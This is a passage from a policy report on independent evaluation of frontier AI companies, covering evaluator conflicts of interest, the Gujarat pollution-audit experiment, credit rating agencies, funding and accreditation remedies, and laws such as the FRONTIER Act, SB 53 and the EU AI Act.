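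Evaluators also have to decide how to grade a company that refuses access. Grading on their best guess rewards companies that withhold damaging information. If they assume the worst, the company can say that they don't know what it does internally. Shlegeris gives the example of AI Lab Watch, which lost credibility with some Google DeepMind staff after marking Google down on security because the company disclosed little. Brundage and colleagues favour drawing a negative conclusion when a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors do. Evaluators could state alongside each published grade whether it reflects unfavourable evidence or a refusal to supply any.

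A company that controls what an evaluator publishes can shape the report even if every statement in it is true. METR first gave each company participating in its Frontier Risk Report a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence the public report used. Shlegeris calls a conclusion that relies on unstated private facts "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as an insult. The public can learn something from such a report that it could not learn otherwise, but readers have to rely more heavily on the evaluator's reputation.

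Staff move between evaluators and AI developers because both need the same rare skills. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for frontier developers, and must compete with those companies on pay. An evaluator's employee who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it. Those who used to work for a developer may also still own shares in it, which are hard to sell quickly if the company is private, as many AI companies are.

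Philanthropy also creates ties. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more to the research group, including over $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026 alone. Losing that donor would seriously hurt the group. Donors can also have interests in AI companies. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Readers who see METR and the Institute agree about Anthropic should therefore not treat them as entirely unconnected, though this link does not show that Tallinn influenced METR or the Institute's grades.

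### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence of what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its own auditor comes from Indian factories. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, one of India's most industrial states.

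From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Even so, a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Measuring the pollution properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

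The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system, with four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- They paid auditors from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
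- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

To measure the effect, the researchers also had the colleges check some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance with the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. A reading just under the limit probably attracts less suspicion than a very low one. Under the new system, false readings of compliance were 80 percent less common, which implies a rate of about 6 percent.

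The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports the drop as 28 percent. The dirtiest plants improved most. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

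In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditors reported more truthfully under the new system, so it did not work simply by attracting more honest people.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still gain from a reputation for leniency. An auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of the measurements has a reason to invent them.

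The state adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and supported this one, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. J-PAL says software now assigns the auditors, so neither the regulator's staff nor the plants can choose them. The 28 percent reduction was measured in the trial, and the statewide scheme could have done better or worse.

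AI evaluation differs from this in important ways. AI evaluators may disagree about how to bring out a model's abilities, whereas engineers can measure the same chimney with the same instruments. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, so a truthful reading had consequences. The general finding should still apply to AI, since evaluators have an incentive to please their clients whatever those clients make.

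### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely investors are to get their money back. Since the 1970s, the companies that issue the bonds have paid for most ratings, which is the arrangement that Gujarat replaced. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities that few investors could analyse. The banks needed high ratings to sell them, and a bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could go to another.

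The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. 83 percent of the mortgage securities that received this rating in 2006 later lost it.

Many people with no conflict of interest also failed to foresee the fall in house prices, so those failures do not prove that the agencies were protecting their income. Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues are more direct evidence. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency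 paid by issuers had more business at stake.

The reforms that followed were modest. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge upfront for their ratings. A 2010 law restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they rated. The US Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new complex security, but the final law only told the financial regulator to study the idea, and the regulator never adopted it. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

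The agencies' ratings had great commercial value because many investors could buy only highly rated bonds. AI evaluations do not yet have that value. If insurers or hospitals begin to require that AI systems pass an evaluation, developers will have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator. It would be better to settle who pays the evaluators before that happens.

### Who could pay and who could choose

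The remedies for AI address different weaknesses, and each has a cost.

| Remedy | What it should prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Payment by the company under examination | Companies have to join, and someone has to run the pool fairly |
| Assignment by an outside body | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | The evaluator may lack the right skills or knowledge of the company |
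| Disclosure of ties | Hidden conflicts | The conflict remains, and readers have to interpret it |
| Cooling-off periods | Favours to a past or future employer | Fewer experts are available |
| Legal protection | Lawsuits and bans that deter honest testing | Victims of a careless evaluation may find it harder to sue |
| Accreditation | Incompetent evaluators | Small evaluators may be unable to afford it, and it can entrench poor methods |
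| An auditor of auditors | Careless or dishonest evaluations | It needs legal powers, money and scarce staff |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a shared fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. (They held fellowships at the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, both of which grade AI companies.) Each leading company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company that spends $19 billion, this would be:

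$19 billion × 0.0005 = $9.5 million

That contribution would pay for at most nine audits of moderate depth, which Brundage and colleagues estimate cost $1 million or more each. The proposal would cost very little compared with what companies spend on data centres.

The fund's weakness is that companies would join voluntarily, so one that disliked an evaluation could leave. That loss would matter because the fund would have only a handful of contributors. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund but suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, provide the initial money. A compulsory levy would be harder to avoid but would require legislation.

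Brundage and colleagues also considered payment by insurers, regulators or the businesses that use AI. Insurers have good reason to want accurate evaluations, since they lose money if an evaluator understates a risk. But they have little reason to pay for research on harms that their policies exclude, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay. Brundage and colleagues recommended no payment model and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. OpenAI was still choosing its own evaluators in the embedded assessments it announced that November.

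Random assignment would be hard to copy because AI evaluators are not interchangeable. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on the safety evaluation of frontier AI. Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff and METR 21 to 50, while AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A lottery could assign a deception specialist to study biological weapons. An outside body could instead choose at random among the qualified evaluators in each specialism, though some specialisms may have only one or two.

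Koivula and Tlaie suggest limiting how long an evaluator can work with one company. This makes the evaluator less likely to become friendly with the company, but each replacement has to spend weeks learning the company's systems. Repeat checks may be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to adopt. A developer could keep a copy of each tested model, and another evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the tests on it.

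### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and legal protection

Every evaluator could disclose its ties now with almost no effort or expense, but disclosure is a weak remedy on its own. In an experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that advisers gave more biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict of interest, and that the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure works better when an editor or purchasing officer uses it to reject evaluators with conflicts than when consumers are left to weigh it in a footnote.

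A cooling-off period bars people from examining a company they recently worked for, or from joining one they recently examined. If it lasted two years, an evaluator could lose its best candidates, because few people outside the leading developers know how frontier models work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical jobs on an audit without leading it. Lead auditors should own no direct shares in the company, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs.

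They also want audit firms to avoid relying heavily on a single client. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm might need a higher cap or other kinds of work.

Legal protection is for honest evaluators who might otherwise be afraid to test or publish. A company could sue over a finding that lowered its share price, and a small evaluator could not afford the case even if it won. Terms of service also usually forbid deliberately provoking bad behaviour from an AI system, so companies can suspend the accounts of researchers who do it. Google's removal of Common Sense Media's test accounts had a similar effect, whatever the reason.

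A safe harbour would protect people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as giving the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it. Developers can offer this protection without a law by promising in their terms of service not to sue or ban such researchers. Software companies have made similar promises to people who report security holes.

Too much protection from liability would remove a reason to be careful. If a certified chatbot gives fatal advice, and neither the developer nor the evaluator is liable, the victim's family has nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore oppose blanket immunity and would require evaluators to show that they had followed good practice. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that specialised insurance for evaluators would also help. Victims could still claim compensation, but the price of the insurance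 could keep small nonprofits out.

### Accreditation and the British roadmap

Brown would set up accreditation first, because clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Brown heads a firm that could gain from excluding weaker competitors and so is not a neutral judge, but clients do have this problem.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the same problem across the AI assurance industry. Assurance covers audits, testing and other ways of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The government counted more than 524 companies in the British market in 2024, worth about £1 billion to the economy, but could not say how good their services were. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, had issued any.

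The government considered three ways to raise quality. It could support qualifications for individual assessors, certify particular methods such as a bias audit, or accredit whole firms. It chose to start with individuals because the standards needed for the other two were still too few and too new. Certifying a method could suggest that experts agree on it when they do not, and could discourage firms from improving it. Certification can also be slow, and took an average of six months to a year under an established scheme for cybersecurity products.

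The roadmap promised a group of professional bodies and other organisations that would write a voluntary code of ethics in its first year, set out the skills assessors need and map the information they require from clients. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications to open in spring 2026. These steps are cautious, because a voluntary code cannot stop a dishonest firm from trading and the roadmap leaves clients free to choose and pay their own assessors.

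*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, supports some of this caution. It draws on interviews with 15 assurance professionals and experts. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical, legal and risk management skills, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should issue certificates. Some thought that standards could narrow an assessment too much. Groves and colleagues recommend separate qualifications for different specialisms, since someone who audits lending software needs different knowledge from someone who audits social media.

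The study also defines its terms more strictly than most of the industry does. It calls an assessor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company, and "third-party" only if it has none. By that definition, Apollo's work inside OpenAI is second-party assessment. Using these terms in public would help readers see that an assessor has ties to the company without having to find the contract.

Evaluators have begun to set rules for themselves. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Brundage and colleagues, its first standard, AEF-1, prohibits payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. (Brundage works at AVERI, another founding member.) The rules can spread quickly because they don't require legislation, but evaluators can choose not to follow them.

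### Who would audit the auditors

Financial auditing went through a similar stage before the Enron scandal. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company, while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees, and did not expose the fraud that destroyed Enron. In response, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, a nonprofit that writes rules for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Companies still pay the firms that audit them.

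Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would set standards for evaluators, accredit them, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation for serious failures. It could also have a separate evaluator repeat an audit with the same access. To make capture harder, the body would draw funding from several sources, include many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and seek recognition from more than one government.

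Such a body can have the same weaknesses as the firms it oversees. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB staff who had joined KPMG had helped obtain the information. An equivalent body for AI evaluators would hire from an even smaller group of experts, so it would need cooling-off rules. It would also compete for staff with the evaluators it inspected.

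Another layer of oversight helps with the regress only if its work is easier to check than the work below it. The Gujarat regulator could catch a false report by comparing two readings from the same plant, without knowing more chemistry than the auditors. An AI oversight body could similarly rerun repeatable tests and compare the results, and a journalist could check whether it published them. A judgement such as METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe would be much harder to check. For such judgements, the body could ask several evaluators with different funders to examine the same evidence separately, and it could then publish their disagreements.

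## Whether companies act on findings, and laws that would require it

Publishing evaluators' disagreements does not make a company fix anything. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, November 2026) looked for evidence of fixes. It covers 1,120 distinct findings from 449 reports on frontier AI that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026.

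They then narrowed these to 211 adverse findings from actual tests. Each concerned an identifiable model or developer and could indicate a safety hazard under developers' published safety frameworks. Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of those 179 findings, or 86 percent. To count, a response had to be a concrete step, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to describe the step publicly and credit the finding.

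Governments did little more. The study documented some policy use of 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

### What public silence can hide

The 86 percent measures what companies have said in public, and they may have done more. A company might fix a fault without mentioning the evaluator, or keep quiet because describing the fix would help attackers get around it. It might also have already found the fault itself. Google said it had made changes to Search before Common Sense Media published its report, but those changes would not have counted here unless Google had announced them and credited the testers.

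Suppose companies quietly fixed half of the 154 findings. They would then have acted on:

(25 + 0.5 × 154) / 179 = 57 percent

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the true share is half, a tenth or nearly all. The study also started from published reports, so it missed findings that evaluators had to keep confidential. These may include faults that companies fixed before release and faults that they hid. Some of the 25 documented fixes may not have worked.

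The silence still matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on a model. A user who reads that an evaluator got past a chatbot's safeguards in March needs to know whether the same method works in June, but for most significant findings that information is not public.

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot order changes. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, however, the department must reply in writing within 90 days on whether it will adopt the recommendation, and the reply is public. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently.

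### New York City's hiring-tool law

A law can require an outside assessment and still change very little. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using a covered hiring tool unless an independent auditor has calculated its impact ratios within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the other 373 employers may not have used a covered tool, so the missing reports do not prove that they broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output counts for more than any other criterion or can overrule a human decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this definition. An employer that concludes its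 recruiters always make the final decision posts nothing, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that ignores the law.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, as one would expect when applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them.

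The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can post the figure and keep using the tool, although older discrimination laws still apply. Those laws give the employer a reason not to post the figure, since a rejected applicant could use it in court, while the city's fine for a first violation is at most $500.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, uses New York's law as a cautionary example, saying its scope was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. More generally, it warns that a badly designed scheme can miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. New York's law addressed a harm that affects many people but let most employers decide that they were exempt.

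### How independent verification organisations would work

The model that most American proposals now build on is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that government licenses to check AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for it, sets out the basic design in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. For an invented study app, it might work like this:

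1. The government sets an outcome. For example, the app must direct at least 95 percent of children who describe suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
2. Private organisations apply for licences, and each explains how it would measure that outcome.
3. The app's maker chooses a licensed IVO and gives it access.
4. The IVO tests the app with its own methods and reports what needs fixing.
5. If the app meets the standard, its maker can advertise the fact. It may also get cheaper insurance or protection from some lawsuits.
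6. The government keeps checking the IVOs and withdraws the licence of any that does poor work.

The government decides what counts as safe enough but does not have to write the tests. Fathom argues that officials lack the speed and expertise to regulate AI alone, and that rules about procedure tend to produce paperwork. An independent verification organization (IVO) could change its tests every month without waiting for a new law.

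Fathom also expects competition between IVOs to cause a "race to the top" in the quality of testing. The experience of the credit rating agencies suggests that competition would lower quality if developers choose and pay their verifiers. The threat of losing a licence gives IVOs a reason to test well, and it could be strong for common harms, because somebody will notice if the study app fails children every week. The threat is weak for rare catastrophes, because an IVO that wrongly approved a dangerous model could keep a clean record for years.

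Panelists at a Fathom workshop in February 2026 said the market for outside assurance had not yet developed at scale. They said companies were not asking for enough of it, and investors hesitated to fund firms that might provide it. This is one reason to make verification compulsory.

### From a discussion draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would license IVOs. Every large frontier developer with over $500 million in revenue would have to hire an IVO, which would report its audits to CAISI. The draft would also override state laws aimed at AI development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's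 *Frontier AI Goes Federal* highlights this clause in its comparison of the draft with those laws.

Seven weeks later, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier part as a separate bill. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two layers of outside checking.

The first applies to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. Each company would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether the company follows its published safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

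The second applies to companies with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period. They would also have to hire a licensed IVO, which would judge whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. A company could fully follow a weak framework, pass the audit, and still get a bad report from the IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months, and each report would trigger a deadline.

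| Time after the company receives the report | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At once | The Commerce Department gets the same report |
| Within 14 days | The company tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations |
| Within 7 days of that reply | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is enough |
| Within 30 days | The company sends the department a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the original report |

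Missing a deadline could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill does not directly fine a company for rejecting a recommendation, but it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Whether a company must act on a bad report would therefore depend on regulations the department has not yet written.

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order only on a new finding.

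Several provisions deal with problems that evaluators have met in voluntary work. An IVO could ask for unredacted records and talk to staff, and its report would have to describe any material limit on its access. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that. Officials who thought a company had redacted too much could ask the department to look at the full text, a power nobody had when Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence.

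But the bill would only partly fill the gap that Casper and colleagues found. The company would have to publish the IVO's report, but its written reply would go to the IVO and the summary to the department. If an IVO reported a serious weakness in January, the public might have to wait for the July report to find out whether the company had dealt with it. The IVO's urgent reports between the regular ones would not have to be published.

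### What counts as acceptable risk

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. A company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the probability and size of both.

This sounds precise, but it leaves a great deal to the IVO. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year, and the catastrophe that people fear would cost $2 trillion. The two balance when:

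$50 billion / $2 trillion = 2.5 percent a year

An IVO would approve the model if it estimated the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and reject it if it estimated 4 percent. Well-informed people disagree by much more than that about the risks of advanced AI, and no existing test could settle the disagreement. The rule also allows more risk for a more valuable model. With benefits of $200 billion, it would allow a 10 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, although the people who benefit may not be the people who bear the risk.

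The bill's scope is also narrow in a way the Center for Democracy and Technology warns about. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not a hiring tool that rejects the wrong people or a chatbot that gives poor medical advice. This year, people are far more likely to encounter the problems the bill omits.

### State laws and the European rules

Connecticut and Virginia have taken up the IVO model more cautiously. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary pilot in Connecticut where the state sets safety outcomes, independent experts check whether products meet them, and companies that pass can say so publicly. Virginia ordered a formal study of the idea in April 2026. Fathom supports both efforts. A pilot is a sensible way to find out whether any company will volunteer and whether different IVOs reach the same verdict on the same product.

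California relies mainly on disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. They must also disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they do not have to use any. A company that breaks its own framework or misleads the public can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

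*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, defends this as a way for government to gather evidence before committing to stricter rules, but says California still needs to strengthen its system of outside assessment. One of the writers works at the evaluator Transluce, and another has since joined Anthropic. California lawmakers also considered mandatory audits in 2026. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* groups them with California's as laws centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

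The European Union goes further on paper. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is realistic given how few evaluators exist, but a company could abuse it by not searching very hard.

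The companies choose their own evaluators and report to the EU's AI Office before release. The public gets a summary only if publication is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office can also appoint its own experts to test a model. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission could start enforcing these rules, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn.

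| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who picks the evaluator | What the public sees | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | Employer | Summary of impact ratios | Nothing under this law |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, partly replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed IVOs | No publication of audits in the sponsors' summary | IVO can refer violations to prosecutors |
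| FRONTIER Act | Introduced, not law | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Redacted reports | Written reply, possible orders and fines |
| Connecticut's pilot | Authorised | Voluntary scheme | A sign that a product passed | Product does not earn the sign |
| Virginia's study | Ordered in April | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developer, if it wants one | Safety framework and reports on new models | Nothing automatic, but penalties for breaking the framework |
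| EU AI Act and code | In force | Developer, though the AI Office can appoint its own experts | Summaries where needed | Fines, restrictions or withdrawal |

Unlike the experiment in Gujarat, none of these measures takes the choice of evaluator for routine checks away from the company. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to limiting that choice, because the Commerce Department would have to determine that an IVO is independent of the AI industry before licensing it.

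LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. The largest developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire an IVO, so the first report might not appear until the second half of 2028.

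### What companies and campaigners want

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say they favour outside checks, but have proposed different versions. According to Fathom, Anthropic's June 2026 plan calls for licensed evaluators, pooled funding and protection against companies shopping for a lenient verdict. Anthropic would also let government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. This is a stronger power than anyone would have under the June draft without going to court.

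OpenAI published its blueprint on 2 June, two days before the draft. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which examines the blueprint provision by provision, notes that it came one day after a White House order on AI security. Fathom's comparison rated the blueprint the weakest of the three plans. Under the blueprint, developers would hire their own auditors without a licensing system, CAISI would set the audit method but not the safety standard, and government would only advise.

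By September OpenAI had endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill includes licensing and emergency orders, which make it tougher than the rules OpenAI had proposed three months earlier. It would also replace several state laws with one national set of rules, which companies tend to want.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers fund and the government supervises. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body to test models before release. Such a body could start work without waiting for Congress, but it would also put the companies close to the people who set their standards.

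A group of civil society organisations objected to this in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for government to set the standards and for audits to be both mandatory and independent. The signatories include Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, all of which already assess AI products or companies. They also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could add to. The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from setting their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and its sponsors name California's SB 53 as an example of such rules.

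Some evaluators were more satisfied. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI praised the bill's auditing provisions and said it limited state law more narrowly than the June draft. AVERI works on auditing frontier AI, so a law requiring audits would raise demand for its expertise.

The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise than a company has. But it doubts that today's tests are reliable, and a law requiring them could entrench the wrong ones. The IVO model sets outcomes and lets the tests change, which reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

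Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. The voluntary part is less convincing because the makers of the worst hiring tools and homework apps have the least reason to seek verification. In New York, few companies took part when they could decide for themselves that a rule did not cover them.

### Whether a certificate should protect a company from lawsuits

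Fathom lists "tort protection" among the possible rewards for developers that take part. A tort is a wrong, such as carelessness that injures someone, for which the victim can sue. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, originally offered certified developers a defence against such lawsuits. It did not become law that year.

In the worked example of a certifier, 20 of the 110 certified products were bad. If a certificate gave makers full immunity from lawsuits, people harmed by those 20 products could not recover anything from them. Makers would also have less reason to keep looking for faults after passing the test. Lawsuits are one of the few checks that can work even when no evaluator anticipated the problem.

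Supporters can reply that companies need a reason to join a voluntary scheme and are unsure what courts will consider careful enough. A narrower protection would meet much of this need. A court could treat a certificate as evidence that the company took care, but let the injured person argue otherwise. The protection could cover only the tested version and the tested harm, and a company could lose it by hiding information from the IVO.

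Under the FRONTIER Act, victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury that it caused through wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and the department's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Some limit on liability is reasonable, because few insurers would cover a small nonprofit against a billion-dollar disaster. But this limit also protects an IVO that was careless, and the main penalty left is the loss of its licence.

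### Private bodies with public powers

An IVO would do work that people normally expect of a public authority. It would largely decide what "acceptable" means for a given model by choosing its methods and its estimate of the risk. Its referral could lead to a shutdown. Yet voters could not remove its managers, and the bill exempts the IVO's reports to government from freedom of information requests.

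Europe's breast implant scandal shows how this can go wrong. The French company PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women until regulators stopped it in 2010. A private German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system. PIP chose and paid the certifier, as EU law allowed, and knew when inspectors were coming, so staff could hide the evidence. The certifier looked mainly at records and procedures, and said PIP had deceived it too. Europe later introduced unannounced inspections. An IVO that tested only the model a developer handed over, on a date agreed in advance, would have the same weakness.

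Government could do the testing itself. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed principles that include a federal role in testing. Public testers answer to elected politicians and do not need developers' fees, but they can come under political pressure and would struggle to hire enough people at government salaries. The UK's AISI has shown that a government can attract good staff, but it still depends on companies for early access to models.

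The FRONTIER Act leaves the strongest power, suspending a model, to the Secretary of Commerce. An IVO can only refer a case, and the company can appeal a suspension in court. The department can order a repeat assessment at any time, which would allow something like Gujarat's repeat checks. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether IVOs were independent. These are good safeguards if the department has staff who can tell a careful report from a careless one. Otherwise, it will have to accept whatever the IVOs tell it.

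### Who has to prove what

A more basic objection is that testing schemes put the burden of proof on the wrong party. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that companies should not build systems that might cause human extinction until they can show that this will not happen. In the essay's view, evaluators such as METR, Apollo and AISI reverse this burden, so that a company may go ahead unless somebody else shows that a particular model is dangerous, and the public or charities pay for the attempt.

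Who bears the burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive, for example because it found no dangerous answers but was too small to rule out rare ones. If the public has to prove danger, the company can release the model after such a test, but if the company has to prove safety, it must run far more trials or wait.

The essay also argues that evaluations make sense only if laws require companies to act on them, and that no such laws exist. It adds that evaluators draw money and attention away from the campaign for those laws. The Belfer study supports part of this, since it found one binding action among 211 adverse findings. The essay offers less evidence that evaluators have taken money and attention from campaigners, who might not have received the same money or persuaded the same officials even without evaluators.

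One reader of the essay pointed out that laws do exist, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and said that evaluators' work had helped get such laws passed. The 40 findings with some documented use in policy modestly support this claim about evaluators' work. Other readers described a chicken-and-egg problem. Legislators are reluctant to require a test that nobody knows how to run, so developing tests now makes a stricter law easier to pass later.

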